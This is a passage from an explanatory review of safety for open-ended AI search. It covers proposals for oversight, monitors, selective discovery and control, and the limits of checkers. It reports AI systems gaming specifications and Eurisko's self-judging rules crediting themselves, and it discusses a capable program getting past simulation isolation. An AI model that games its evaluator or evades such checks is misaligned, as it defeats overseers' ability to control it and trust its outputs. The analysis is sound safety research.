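is near 1 if the shared history made no difference and near 0 if it had already settled the outcome. As an invented example, suppose D₀ is 40, copies that split after 1,000 generations differ by 36, and copies that split after 5,000 differ by 4. The ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so something between those two points fixed the result, and an overseer would know when to look most closely. If D₀ itself is small, the starting conditions decide the outcome and chance matters little.

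If the copies diverge widely, a safety test on one run is little help in predicting the next. If they turn out alike, designers can predict the outcome, but it may still be bad, because every copy might produce deceptive agents.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested running searches under many combinations of selection pressures, settings and worlds to find levers, meaning conditions that reliably steer the results in a known direction. The most useful lever would produce cooperative and friendly agents, and the paper cites earlier work on how moral behaviour might emerge in artificial life. Such an experiment would also test Clune's fear that ruthless competition breeds ruthless agents. A lever would have to work across many random seeds and in worlds outside the original experiment, because anyone who tries thousands of combinations will find some that seem to work by luck. Even then, it would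 have been shown to work only in small systems, while the agents that worry Clune would come from very large ones.

A more ambitious version would automate the choice of conditions. The designer writes down the ideal objective exactly, and a trained controller turns it into explicit incentives, such as rules for who may breed in an artificial world. The controller succeeds if the search then produces agents that maximise the stated objective. Success on objectives not used in training would be strong evidence that open-ended search can be steered. Although the controller does steer the search, Ecoffet and colleagues meant it mainly as a way to measure how steerable the search is. They acknowledged that it leaves the specification problem unsolved, because it assumes that someone has already coded the designer's intentions without error.

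A negative result would be harder to interpret. Each training example for the controller is a complete run of the search, so a laboratory could probably train it only on short runs in simple worlds. If the controller then failed, nobody could tell whether open-ended search is hard to steer or the controller had too little training.

Automatic interpretability would examine the agents that a search produces, rather than the search itself. Interpretability methods try to explain what a neural network is doing, for example by finding the inputs that activate a given neuron. As of 2020, they often required manual analysis and suited particular kinds of network. An open-ended search may produce kinds that no human designed. Neuroscientists face a similar task with the brain and are still far from completing it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore wanted methods that could analyze an unfamiliar architecture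 automatically. As a first step, they suggested trying existing methods on agents from current open-ended searches.

They admitted that interpretability is too ill-defined to turn easily into a machine learning problem, and they gave no criterion for success. One reasonable criterion is whether a method predicts what an agent will do in new situations. For the robot from the mazes with red exits, a good method would reveal, before the robot encounters a red fire extinguisher, that it seeks red things. The method would also have to keep up with the search, since an explanation of the current agent may not fit later ones.

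The last measurement concerns the move from simulation to reality. Ecoffet and colleagues thought that many near-term risks would come from agents that work in simulation and fail outside it. Testing this directly takes a robot, a simulation of the robot, and a physical copy of the simulated surroundings. With a system like POET, someone would have to build each new obstacle course by hand. Ecoffet and colleagues hoped that a laboratory would publish a standard procedure using off-the-shelf robots, but they also proposed a less demanding test in which agents train in one simulator and a more accurate one stands in for the real world. For POET, researchers could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics engine.

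It would be encouraging if POET's walkers kept their scores in the second simulator, or recovered them after a little more training. But programmers write both simulators and may leave the same things out of each, and the paper acknowledges that the substitute does not fully represent a real transfer. Clune was less worried about this step in 2019. He expected a general AI to learn fast enough to adapt to the real world without a special transfer technique. Such an AI may become competent this way, but a robot that learns on the spot in a real office faces the problem of safe exploration that Lehman describes.

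### Proposals that exert control

Ecoffet and colleagues extended Lehman's idea of human selection to open-ended search. People could choose which agents reproduce, change the incentives during the run, stop an agent that is about to do harm, or keep breeding the finished products, as the fox breeders did. An earlier experiment had found that human choices made novelty search more efficient, but nobody had yet checked whether they also made the products safer. Because human attention is scarce, the paper suggests using a preference model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between examples and then makes such choices itself. Researchers had already trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents this way. The approach would succeed if it made the products safer without requiring too many human judgements.

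A preference model is a neural network that scores artefacts, and the search keeps whatever scores well. The fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues show how this could go wrong. Their search used a classifier instead of a preference model, and it filled its archive with images that scored almost perfectly but meant nothing to people. Searching for novelty adds to the problem because it moves steadily away from the model's training examples.

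Other evidence is more favourable. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune evolved solid objects and had a classifier judge each one from six angles, multiplying the six confidences together. For each of 20 categories in which the search had done well, 23 people ranked three objects: one that the classifier had accepted with high confidence, one it had accepted with moderate confidence, and one from an unrelated category. Their rankings generally agreed with the classifier's, and the unrelated object never came first. A classifier is probably harder to fool from six angles at once than from one. A preference model might likewise be safer if it judged each agent in many situations, although that would not help with a fault that appears in none of them.

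### Selective discovery

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues' most distinctive proposal was to study selective discovery, or whether a search can find what its designer wants without ever trying out something catastrophic. They proposed a benchmark based on the Innovation Engine, a system that uses MAP-Elites to evolve images, with the 1,000 ImageNet categories as niches and a classifier's confidence as the score. The designer gives the search lists of wanted and forbidden niches. The search has to fill every wanted niche with a high-scoring image without ever producing a high-scoring image for a forbidden one, and it can control only which images in the archive it breeds from. In a simpler benchmark, novelty search has to find as many new ways for a robot to move as possible without ever evaluating a robot that hits a wall.

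The notation that *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses for quality diversity helps to state the strict form of the task. Each candidate x has a quality f(x) and a descriptor d(x), which says what niche it belongs to. Let W be the set of wanted niches, F the set of forbidden ones and θ the required quality. The search succeeds if

- for every niche w in W, it finds some x with d(x) = w and f(x) ≥ θ, and
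- it never evaluates any x with d(x) in F.

The second condition is the difficult one, because finding d(x) usually requires evaluating x. Mouret and Clune note that, in MAP-Elites generally, nobody knows in advance which niche a new candidate will land in. If they did, they could work through the grid one cell at a time.

A small invented example shows what careful breeding can and cannot do. Suppose a company evolves warehouse robots on a grid of nine niches, and the score is the percentage of deliveries that a robot completes. Heavy, fast robots could injure people, so that niche is forbidden. The company wants a fast robot of medium weight that scores at least 80. The archive so far looks like this:

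| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 60 | 45 (wanted: 80) | forbidden |
| **Medium speed** | 70 | 75 | 65 |
| **Slow** | 80 | 85 | 70 |

Suppose also that an altered copy of a robot has a 10% chance of landing in each niche directly above, below, left or right of its parent's, and otherwise stays in its parent's niche.

Ordinary MAP-Elites picks parents at random from the eight occupied niches. Two of them border the forbidden niche, so each new robot has a 2/8 × 10% = 2.5% chance of landing there. If r is the risk per robot, the chance of at least one forbidden robot among n is

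1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.025 and n = 100, this comes to 92%.

The company could reduce the risk to zero by refusing to breed from the two bordering niches, but one of them is the wanted niche. Breeding from the robot already there would put 70% of its offspring in the wanted niche, so 100 offspring would give about 70 candidates, along with about 10 forbidden robots. Breeding from the light, fast robot would be safer but would put only 10% of the offspring in the wanted niche, so the company would need about 700 offspring, seven times as many, to get the same 70 candidates.

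It also depends on offspring never landing more than one niche away. If one robot in 1,000 jumped straight into the forbidden niche, regardless of its parent, the careful strategy would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one forbidden robot among its 700 offspring. The risk is much higher in longer searches. Lehman and colleagues evaluated 2.5 million objects in each of their two main runs. To keep the chance of even one forbidden evaluation below 1% in a run of that length, the risk per candidate would have to be below about four in a billion.

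Such jumps also help make MAP-Elites productive by carrying discoveries from one niche to another. Choosing parents carefully can make forbidden discoveries rarer, but it cannot rule them out while such jumps remain possible. Doing so would require screening each candidate before evaluating it, perhaps with a learned blocker of the kind Lehman described, and the blocker's error rate would then replace r. Ecoffet and colleagues recognised that a guarantee might have to be partial, since they asked how many resources it takes to avoid the problem areas at a given level of confidence.

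The image benchmark is easier than the robot example because the classifier gives every image some confidence in every category, and only a high score in a forbidden category counts as failure. If the classifier's confidence in a forbidden category rises from 1% to 5%, the search can stop breeding from that line. This works for dangers that grow gradually, but there may be no such warning before a robot hits a wall or an AI suddenly becomes capable.

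Choosing parents carefully requires little change to the algorithm. Lehman and colleagues had already given each niche a counter that set its relative chance of being picked as a parent. The counter started at 10, fell by one whenever an offspring failed to improve any niche, and returned to 10 when an offspring succeeded. A designer could also lower it whenever offspring score too well in a forbidden category.

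Ecoffet and colleagues thought a search might also use the relations in meaning between niches. Earlier experiments give this some support. In one run by Nguyen and colleagues, one type of image received high confidence for three kinds of lizard, so a search that has to avoid one lizard should probably avoid all three. But a classifier can also confuse things that are unrelated in meaning. When Lehman and colleagues printed their evolved hammerhead shark and photographed it, the classifier ranked "hammer" first and the shark eighth. Relations in meaning would not have led a search avoiding hammers to avoid sharks as well.

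A good result on this benchmark would show that a search can comply with a list. But the designer has to write the list before the run begins, and open-ended search is valuable because it produces things nobody thought to list, which must include some of the dangers.

### What the papers left open

Ecoffet and colleagues said they offered "few confident recommendations" for making open-ended search safe, because the problem was complex and few people had studied it. They did not think the evidence could settle whether the conflict between creativity and control has a productive solution, or whether it is hopeless to expect good results from intervening in a complex ecology. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah wrote that most readers would already know the proposals on interpretability, benchmarks, human selection, safe exploration and transfer from simulation. The forking experiment,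 the sweeps and the learned controller are more specific to open-ended search, and all three mainly measure control. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) still called the risks underexplored in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*.

The largest practical gap is isolation. None of the three papers gives detailed advice on sandboxes, on a search's network access, or on who may take an agent out of the system and under what conditions. Such advice may have seemed unnecessary because the agents were two-legged walkers and maze runners that could do nothing outside their simulators. Lehman did describe simulation as a protective buffer between an evolving controller and the real world, but he was thinking of robots colliding with objects. A capable program that writes code could get past that buffer in ways that a walker cannot.

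The papers also lack a rule for stopping the search, although Clune's greatest fear was a search that succeeds overnight. Under the 2020 proposals, human overseers could halt a single dangerous agent, but Ecoffet and colleagues did not set a level of ability at which the whole search should pause, or propose a test to run before giving it more computation. They did not address Clune's question about suffering, which would call for limits on what the search does to its agents as well as on what the agents do to people.

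## What did the 2024 paper on superhuman AI recommend, and what did its critics add?

Until 2024, writers on the safety of open-ended AI had described such systems only informally. That year, Hughes and colleagues offered a formal definition and used it to argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that an open-ended system is useful to people only as long as they can learn from it.

### Novelty and learnability

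The definition involves a system that produces artefacts one after another and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's error at predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts, and let E[…] stand for an average over chance events. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]. An observer who stops learning will always meet something more surprising eventually.
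- **Learnability:** for every T, and for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]. A longer history makes any given artefact easier to predict.

As an invented example, suppose an observer's average errors are as follows:

| Artefacts seen so far | Error on artefact 10 | Error on artefact 20 | Error on artefact 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The errors rise along each row, as novelty requires, and fall down each column, as learnability requires.

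Hughes and colleagues use two noisy televisions to show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows random static. It is learnable because the viewer gradually learns how static behaves, but later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so it soon offers nothing new. The second keeps switching to a random channel. Each switch may surprise the viewer, so this television can be novel, but it isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

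Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is watching. If a system designs ever more unusual aircraft, a student of aerospace engineering may find the designs surprising and learn from them. A mouse could not learn the principles behind them, and an alien who knew far more about aerospace would find nothing new. Open-endedness also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended, with a horizon of one month.

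The 2024 paper acknowledges that its learnability condition is strict, since a single artefact that temporarily confuses the observer would violate it, and suggests a version that tolerates rare exceptions. The novelty condition is looser because it doesn't specify how much harder prediction must become. A prediction error that rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on can satisfy it forever, though few people would call the result a stream of discoveries.

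Some later researchers took over the definition as it stood. *ROTATE* (2025), for example, which trains agents to work with unfamiliar partners, uses both formulas to present its method as open-ended. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, and others approach the subject differently, and Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They measure how much an agent has to know to reach an expected reward of ρ:

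B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the action A has an expected reward of at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; A) is the amount of information about those facts that the choice of action reflects. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising this quantity at a steady rate. An environment with only eight possible actions is not open-ended, however surprising its rewards, because three bits are enough to pick out the best action. Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment amounts to an infinite row of switches, each of which raises or lowers the reward by an unknown amount. About one switch in six helps, so there is always another good one to find.

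Their definition is closer to what most people mean by progress, but it needs a reward, which open-ended search was meant to do without. Like the 2024 definition, it also doesn't account for harm.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, raises a problem that matters more for safety, which is that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to measure, but open-ended systems produce kinds of novelty that nobody can fully anticipate. Hughes and colleagues do require the observer to fix the error measure without any knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could discard the real artefacts and invent more interesting ones. A safety team that tries to predict only a robot's speed and gait could therefore find the robot entirely learnable while it develops a dangerous habit that the team isn't measuring.

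### Must superhuman AI be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues define artificial superhuman intelligence as AI that can accomplish a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They argue that such a system must be capable of open-ended invention, because people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology that way and the system would have to surpass them.

A model trained on a fixed dataset cannot keep producing outputs that are novel to an observer who has learned to model the same data. In principle, some dataset could contain everything a superhuman AI needs to learn, but in practice probably nobody could assemble it beforehand, because people seldom record in full how ideas and inventions came about. The system would instead have to form hypotheses, test them against evidence and learn from the results, as scientists do.

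The argument does not justify its step from performance to novelty. A system can perform at a superhuman level without being open-ended, that is, without continuing to produce new things. For example, engineers could train a model until it outperforms everyone in medicine, law and engineering, and then freeze it. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about AI-GAs. If an AI-GA's objective were to pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, it would not need to produce anything new after passing.

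A defender could reply that discovery is one of the tasks, and that a frozen model would eventually fall behind human scientists. This reply is stronger if the standard for superintelligence is higher, as in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. A research organisation keeps making discoveries for decades, so a system that outdoes it would have to do the same.

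But this supports only the novelty half of the definition. A superhuman scientist might produce theories that no person could follow. It would still be superhuman, but it would not be open-ended for people, because they could not learn from it. Something like this has already happened in Go. Hughes and colleagues note that AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, develops a style so unusual that an average player eventually can no longer learn from it. Superhuman AI may have to keep discovering things, but the paper's main claim about safety also requires that people keep learning from those discoveries, which the argument does not show.

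Hughes and colleagues also expected that scaling up models trained on passively collected data would soon yield diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, list scaling as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are new AI methods, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Their examples of what AI had achieved by 2026 include a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an outside force. Mathematicians had posed that problem, so the AI was working towards a stated goal.

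Directed search can therefore make major discoveries, which weakens the case that superhuman research has to be open-ended. Cao and Yang observe that AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. They think inventing a concept like entropy is harder, since no test could have measured its value when it was new and only later work that used it made that value clear. If superhuman AI has to invent such concepts, Hughes and colleagues' argument regains some of its force.

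### The dangers in the 2024 paper

Hughes and colleagues treat safety as part of open-endedness research. They write that nobody should be trying to build a powerful system with the problems they list, and they call solutions to those problems "minimum specifications". They mostly point to existing research for these solutions.

Some of what an open-ended system creates will be dual-use, meaning it can help or harm people. The danger grows if the system can also act in the world, where it may game its specification or pursue a goal it learned by mistake. Because open-ended search is an aggressive form of exploration, Hughes and colleagues hope to borrow two methods from reinforcement learning: safe exploration, which Lehman had also discussed, and impact regularisation, which penalises an agent's side effects.

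Methods that penalize side effects suit a robot better than an open-ended system that invents things. A side effect is a change that the task did not require, and an open-ended system has no fixed task to compare with. These methods would also miss a recipe for a poison, because it changes nothing in the surroundings until somebody uses it.

To oversee the system, people have to understand its artefacts at least well enough to see why they matter. With the interpretability methods of 2024, this would have taken a lot of work in every new field. Automated interpretability, which the 2020 paper had also called for, might keep up better, but it would need to explain anything the system could create. Hughes and colleagues suggest that developers instead choose designs that are easier to explain, or make teaching people one of the system's goals.

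People who understand an open-ended system may still be unable to steer it, since it often has no well-defined objective for them to change. Hughes and colleagues suggested human feedback, as the 2020 paper did, and added that the system must actively alert its users to unexpected and possibly important artefacts. This is useful because users cannot ask about a discovery they do not know exists. They wrote that steering such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended was an open problem. Steering matters for usefulness as well as safety, since a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins may end up producing obscure theorems and useless proteins.

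Even discoveries that people understand and want may arrive faster than society can adapt. Hughes and colleagues worry about damage to the cooperation that communities, markets and states depend on, and about feedback loops like those in a flash crash, when market prices collapse within minutes. They want decision-makers to be ready to change the rules quickly, including after a new artefact appears. Regulators who act early know little about what they are regulating, but if they wait, a harmful technology may become entrenched. The paper recommends a balance between acting early and waiting, but does not say who should decide it.

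Open-ended systems may also pose risks together that none of them poses alone. For example, two systems might interact in a way that stops both from producing anything new. Society would then lose further progress and the ability to respond to new problems.

### Are understandable systems safe?

Hughes and colleagues' most distinctive claim about safety is that understanding an open-ended system is a core problem for usefulness as well as for safety. They reason that once artefacts become too complex for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for them. If they are right, developers who only want a useful product would still have a reason to keep it understandable.

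This is partly right, since a laboratory has little use for theorems that none of its staff can read. But a system can keep running after it stops being open-ended for people, and it may still be valuable. For example, a company could sell a drug that works even if nobody understood how the system had designed it. Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman AI may have a better memory than people, so its work may remain open-ended for the AI after it stops being open-ended for them. They take this as a reason to give human observers priority when safety is at stake. Developers would have to choose to do this, because the definition of open-endedness does not require it.

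Learnability is also a weaker condition than understanding, because the observer's error must fall but can stay large. In the invented table, seeing six more artefacts reduces the error on artefact 30 only from 9 to 8. An overseer with that record would be learning but still unable to predict later artefacts accurately.

It also matters who can learn from the system. Go experts can keep learning from a program after average players have given up. Similarly, a powerful system might remain learnable for its developers but not for regulators or the public, who would have to take the developers' word for its safety. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a novel and learnable system may leave parts of a problem unexplored. They cite research that found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

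Finally, a system can be easy to understand and still be harmful. Suppose a system designs cyberattacks, each more surprising than the last, and explains them so well that readers get better at predicting the next. It meets both conditions of the definition, but its clear explanations make it more dangerous because they enable more people to carry out the attacks. Nielsen (2024), writing about science and technology in general, observes that deeper understanding gives people more power to damage the world as well as to improve it. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) similarly criticizes open-ended systems for expanding what is possible through exploration without subjecting it to any responsibility.

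Hughes and colleagues partly address this. They list dual-use creations as a separate danger, and they ask for knowledge that benefits humanity as well as being understandable to people. Their claim is best read as covering only oversight. People need to understand something to supervise it, but they must then decide whether anyone should make it and who should have access to it.

### Safety that grows stronger through failures

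Since nobody can foresee every danger, Hughes and colleagues want the safety of open-ended systems to be "anti-fragile", meaning that it gains from disorder. Developers would monitor emerging risks, find their causes and coordinate a rapid response, so that the combined system of people and AI became safer with each failure.

This presumes that people survive the failures. Suppose each failure has a 1% chance of being irreversible. The chance of getting through 100 failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each failure that people survived instead reduced the next one's risk by a tenth, the chance of never suffering an irreversible failure would be about 90%, however many failures followed. So the proposal could help a lot, but only if small failures teach people how to prevent large ones.

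The 2024 definition gives reason for hope because it includes learnability, meaning that experience with earlier artefacts helps people predict later ones. But it also includes novelty, so something more surprising is always still to come, and the safeguards built after earlier failures may not fit it. People also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. Hughes and colleagues want society to avoid tipping points, where a response after the event comes too late. Anti-fragile safety can't replace keeping the system away from them.

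### What Sheth and colleagues added

Sheth and colleagues adopted the 2024 definition and worked out what it implies for safety in a 2025 workshop paper, later revised for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks even when the artefacts are new, which means judging future artefacts as well as existing ones. They chose this definition because engineers often define a safety failure as a departure from intended behaviour, and nobody has specified what an open-ended system should produce.

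They derive the difficulty from the novelty condition. If a larger error means the observer gave an artefact a lower probability, there will always be a later artefact that the observer thought less likely. A team that starts a search for scientific discoveries therefore cannot foresee whether the search will one day produce the recipe for a dangerous virus.

Learnability implies that the team's forecasts improve as the search goes on, but the derivation leaves it out. In practice, much depends on how early the team can predict the recipe. With a month's warning they could stop the search, but a forecast that becomes accurate only at the last step would be useless. The definition sets no minimum warning time, and Sheth and colleagues do not estimate one.

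They also expect harm to be hard to trace. Small changes can spread through a run, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a harmful result or find its cause. The cause may not lie in any single component, because agents without harmful goals can still end up facing incentives that force them to cause harm.

The 2024 paper mainly recommends oversight that adapts as the system changes. People cannot inspect everything, so a cheap monitor would check every artefact and pass suspicious ones to more expensive reviewers. Suppose a search produces a million artefacts, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The reviewers would have to examine about 10,000 artefacts to find 95 dangerous ones, and the monitor would miss the other five.

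Sheth and colleagues also suggest open-ended overseers. One would evolve alongside the main system and judge its artefacts. Another would search for new kinds of harmful artefact, so that people could intervene or abort the run if the main system came too close to one. This search could uncover dangers that no fixed list contains. But an overseer's judgement might drift as it evolves, and the search would build up a collection of harmful artefacts that would need protection.

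The paper also proposes several limits on the search. One would restrict how far new artefacts may depart from familiar and safe behaviour. But if every accepted artefact then counts as familiar, many small steps can still lead far from the starting point.

A complexity budget would limit how complicated artefacts may become, so that people have a chance to understand and evaluate them. Overseers could adjust it during the run. Sheth and colleagues do not say how to measure complexity, but Hughes and colleagues' alternative definition suggests counting the bits an observer needs to describe an artefact, given everything seen so far. An artefact would then use up less of the budget once people had absorbed the ideas behind it. The budget would help people judge artefacts but would not necessarily protect them from harmful ones, since even a very short program can erase a computer's files.

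Sheth and colleagues also want some rules to hold however much the system changes. These could be specific prohibitions, or general principles that a language model applies to new situations. They add that an AI might create and update the principles during the run. That would undermine the idea, because a rule that an AI can rewrite may not last. It would be safer to let the model interpret the rules and leave any changes to people.

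Because the system keeps changing, the paper calls for continuous evaluation, with tests that become harder as the system becomes more capable. It also recommends that testers attack the whole process as well as its parts, for instance by building an environment that is designed to elicit something unsafe from the system. Cao and Yang's point about new concepts applies to these tests too, because a test that relies on today's ideas of harm may miss a danger that only a new idea makes possible.

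Some of these proposals address gaps in the 2020 paper, which covered isolation only briefly and had no rule for stopping a search. Sheth and colleagues recommend testing risky actions in a faithful simulation, and they describe conditions under which overseers should abort a run. They also want policymakers to require audits of "sufficiently capable" systems, and companies to assess catastrophic risks with outside parties. They give no threshold for aborting a run or requiring an audit, so a developer who accepted all of this advice could still not know when to stop a run.

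### In tandem, or before deployment?

Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that safety and open-endedness should advance "in tandem". Sheth and colleagues' workshop paper had a fairly mild title, *Safety Is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, but the 2026 version has a firmer one, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns research and the other concerns release. Hughes and colleagues recommend working in tandem because the right safeguards may depend on how a system works, so researchers cannot finish them before anyone has designed the system. A laboratory could follow this advice and still refuse to deploy anything until the safeguards were ready. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one author of the 2026 paper works, summarizes that paper in *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, which says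 that safety research must advance alongside capabilities. This is nearly the 2024 wording. The 2024 paper is stricter in one respect, since it applies its minimum specifications to what people should build at all.

The 2026 demand is easier to enforce, because a regulator can more easily see whether a company has released a product than whether two research programmes are keeping pace. But it is weaker when the product is open-ended. The most dangerous moment may come during the search, before deployment, as in Clune's scenario of overnight success. And if a system keeps changing after its release, then by Sheth and colleagues' own reasoning the tests it passed earlier will go out of date. Safety work would have to begin before the search and continue for as long as the system runs. Their recommendations on continuous oversight and evaluation imply this, although the title mentions only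 deployment.

Sheth and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that too much caution will hold back the field and leave these systems unable to innovate. They accept that putting safety first may slow progress, and they describe a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty. But they argue that a rule closes off only part of the search space, and the system can still explore the rest.

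The second objection is that current systems are too weak to do great harm, so safety work can wait until they pose concrete dangers. Sheth and colleagues want developers to build safety in from the start. Hughes and colleagues' point about design supports this, because if safeguards depend on how a system works, adding them to a finished system may mean rebuilding it. Waiting is reasonable for a maze-running agent confined to a simulator, but it becomes riskier as systems become able to act outside one.

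The last objection is that open-ended systems are inherently uncontrollable, which makes safeguards futile. Sheth and colleagues concede that no set of rules can cover every unsafe behaviour but maintain that rules can still prevent some failures. That is a good answer when the remaining failures are tolerable. If a system could cause a catastrophe that no safeguard would reliably prevent, the objection would be a reason not to build it.

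## Does limiting novelty defeat the purpose in principle?

Even a safeguard that works might defeat itself. People build open-ended systems to get things that nobody expected, and many of the safeguards restrict what such a system may produce. The worry makes a short argument:

- An open-ended system must keep surprising its observer.
- People can control a system only if they can predict what it will do.
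- So a system that people control is not open-ended.

Several papers come close to this argument. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended systems "increasingly unpredictable by design", and Cao and Yang write that whatever would make an AI open-ended would also make it hard to constrain. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In the free society, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding. In the controlled one, a central agency decides what they study and limits what they may tell each other. The controlled society seems too restricted to get far, but the free one may publish a better way to make biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues say it is unclear how to design a system that gets most of the benefit with little of the risk. That is weaker than the argument above, which implies that no such design exists.

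### How much surprise does open-endedness require?

The novelty condition of the 2024 definition requires surprise to keep rising, but not to rise without limit. Suppose an observer who has seen t artefacts predicts artefact T with an average error of

ℓ(t,T) = 1 − 2^−(T−t)

An observer who has seen none of the artefacts has errors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 on the first three. The errors keep rising, so the system is novel, even though no error exceeds 1. Seeing the first artefact lowers the error on the third from 0.875 to 0.75, and every further artefact lowers it again, so the system is also learnable.

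The definition measures novelty for an observer who stops watching at time t, whereas an overseer keeps watching. In this example, an overseer who has seen everything so far always has an error of 0.5 on the next artefact, however long the system runs. The error can even shrink: with ℓ(t,T) = 2^−t − 2^−T, the system still meets both conditions, but the error on the next artefact halves at every step. A system can therefore meet the definition without its overseer falling behind, although few people would want one like this as a source of discoveries.

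Hughes and colleagues' alternative definition measures surprise in bits. Under this definition, surprise does have to grow without limit, because bits come in whole numbers. Each artefact seen must shorten the description of artefact 100 by at least one bit, so an observer who has seen none of the 99 before it needs at least 99 bits. Even so, a system meets both conditions if artefact T takes T − t bits to describe once the observer has seen the first t artefacts. An overseer who keeps up with this system needs only one bit for the next artefact, but 50 bits for the one 50 ahead. Long-range warnings are therefore much harder to give than short-range ones, which matters if a danger takes a long time to prevent.

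The learnability condition also limits novelty. Hughes and colleagues say POET is learnable because each change to an obstacle course is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to its features. They also note that the rules of Go make the search for new strategies manageable. An open-ended system doesn't have to explore every part of a problem, so a search with a forbidden region can still be open-ended if the rest of the space keeps producing artefacts that are new and learnable.

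### Control without prediction

People can often rule out a harmful property without predicting the artefact. Suppose a program composes melodies of eight notes, choosing each from twelve. There are 12⁸, or about 430 million, possible melodies, so a listener has almost no chance of guessing the next one. But the listener can be sure that the melody will not delete any files, because the program can output only notes.

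The argument that limiting novelty defeats the purpose of open-ended AI is wrong because surprise about design and surprise about harm are different things. The definition of open-endedness allows for this difference, since the observer chooses which features of an artefact to predict. If a system composes melodies, one observer may try to predict the melodies and find them endlessly surprising, while another tries to predict only whether they do damage and finds nothing new. A designer wants both results from the same system.

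In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes a stronger case for unpredictability. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But this conclusion covers only exact and consistent predictions of particular actions. Yampolskiy grants that people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps. The developers of Deep Blue, a chess computer, did not know which moves it would make, but they correctly expected it to try to win.

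That example helps less with open-ended search, because the developers relied on knowing Deep Blue's goal. An overseer without a known goal has to rely on other regularities, such as limits on what a system can do or patterns in its large-scale behaviour. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion that people could at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possible futures. A software designer can set similar limits, for instance by running a program on a computer with no network connection. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computational systems whose large-scale behaviour is sometimes predictable, even though nobody can work out their details without running them. This gives some support to Ecoffet and colleagues' hope that open-ended searches also have predictable regularities, though it does not show that harm can be predicted.

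These methods get weaker as artefacts become more capable. Under Rice's theorem, a computer science result that Yampolskiy also cites, no general method can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But overseers can avoid having to decide every case by rejecting any program they cannot show to be harmless, even if they lose some good ones. The argument therefore does not prove that control is impossible, but control may still exclude many good programs.

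### When every artefact has to pass a check

An open-ended search gives a checker many opportunities to fail. Suppose each artefact the search produces has a 0.001 chance of being harmful and getting past the checker. Over 10,000 artefacts, at least one such failure is nearly certain (99.995%). If the chance per artefact is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure falls to about 1%.

A checker can also become less reliable as new kinds of artefact appear. Cao and Yang point out that a fixed evaluator cannot score things it was never built to represent. If the chance of failure per artefact starts at one in a million but doubles after every 1,000 artefacts, the probability of at least one failure among 10,000 is about 64%, compared with 1% if the chance stays constant. People would have to update the checker as the search goes on. Letting the system do this itself is risky. In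 the 1980s, the program Eurisko could revise the rules it used to judge its own ideas, and some of the rules gained high scores by crediting themselves.

A checker could keep the total risk low by becoming stricter over time, but it would then reject more good artefacts. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to calculate how many. The paper considers an AI that repeatedly proposes changes to itself and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe change with probability TPRₙ, its true positive rate. Scrivens asks for two things at once:

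- Σ δₙ is finite, so that the total risk is limited.
- Σ TPRₙ is infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

A gate that sorts changes by how safe they look has trouble meeting both conditions, because some unsafe changes look just like safe ones. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves of the same width whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart. If B is the total risk allowed over N steps, the largest possible sum of true positive rates is

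U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

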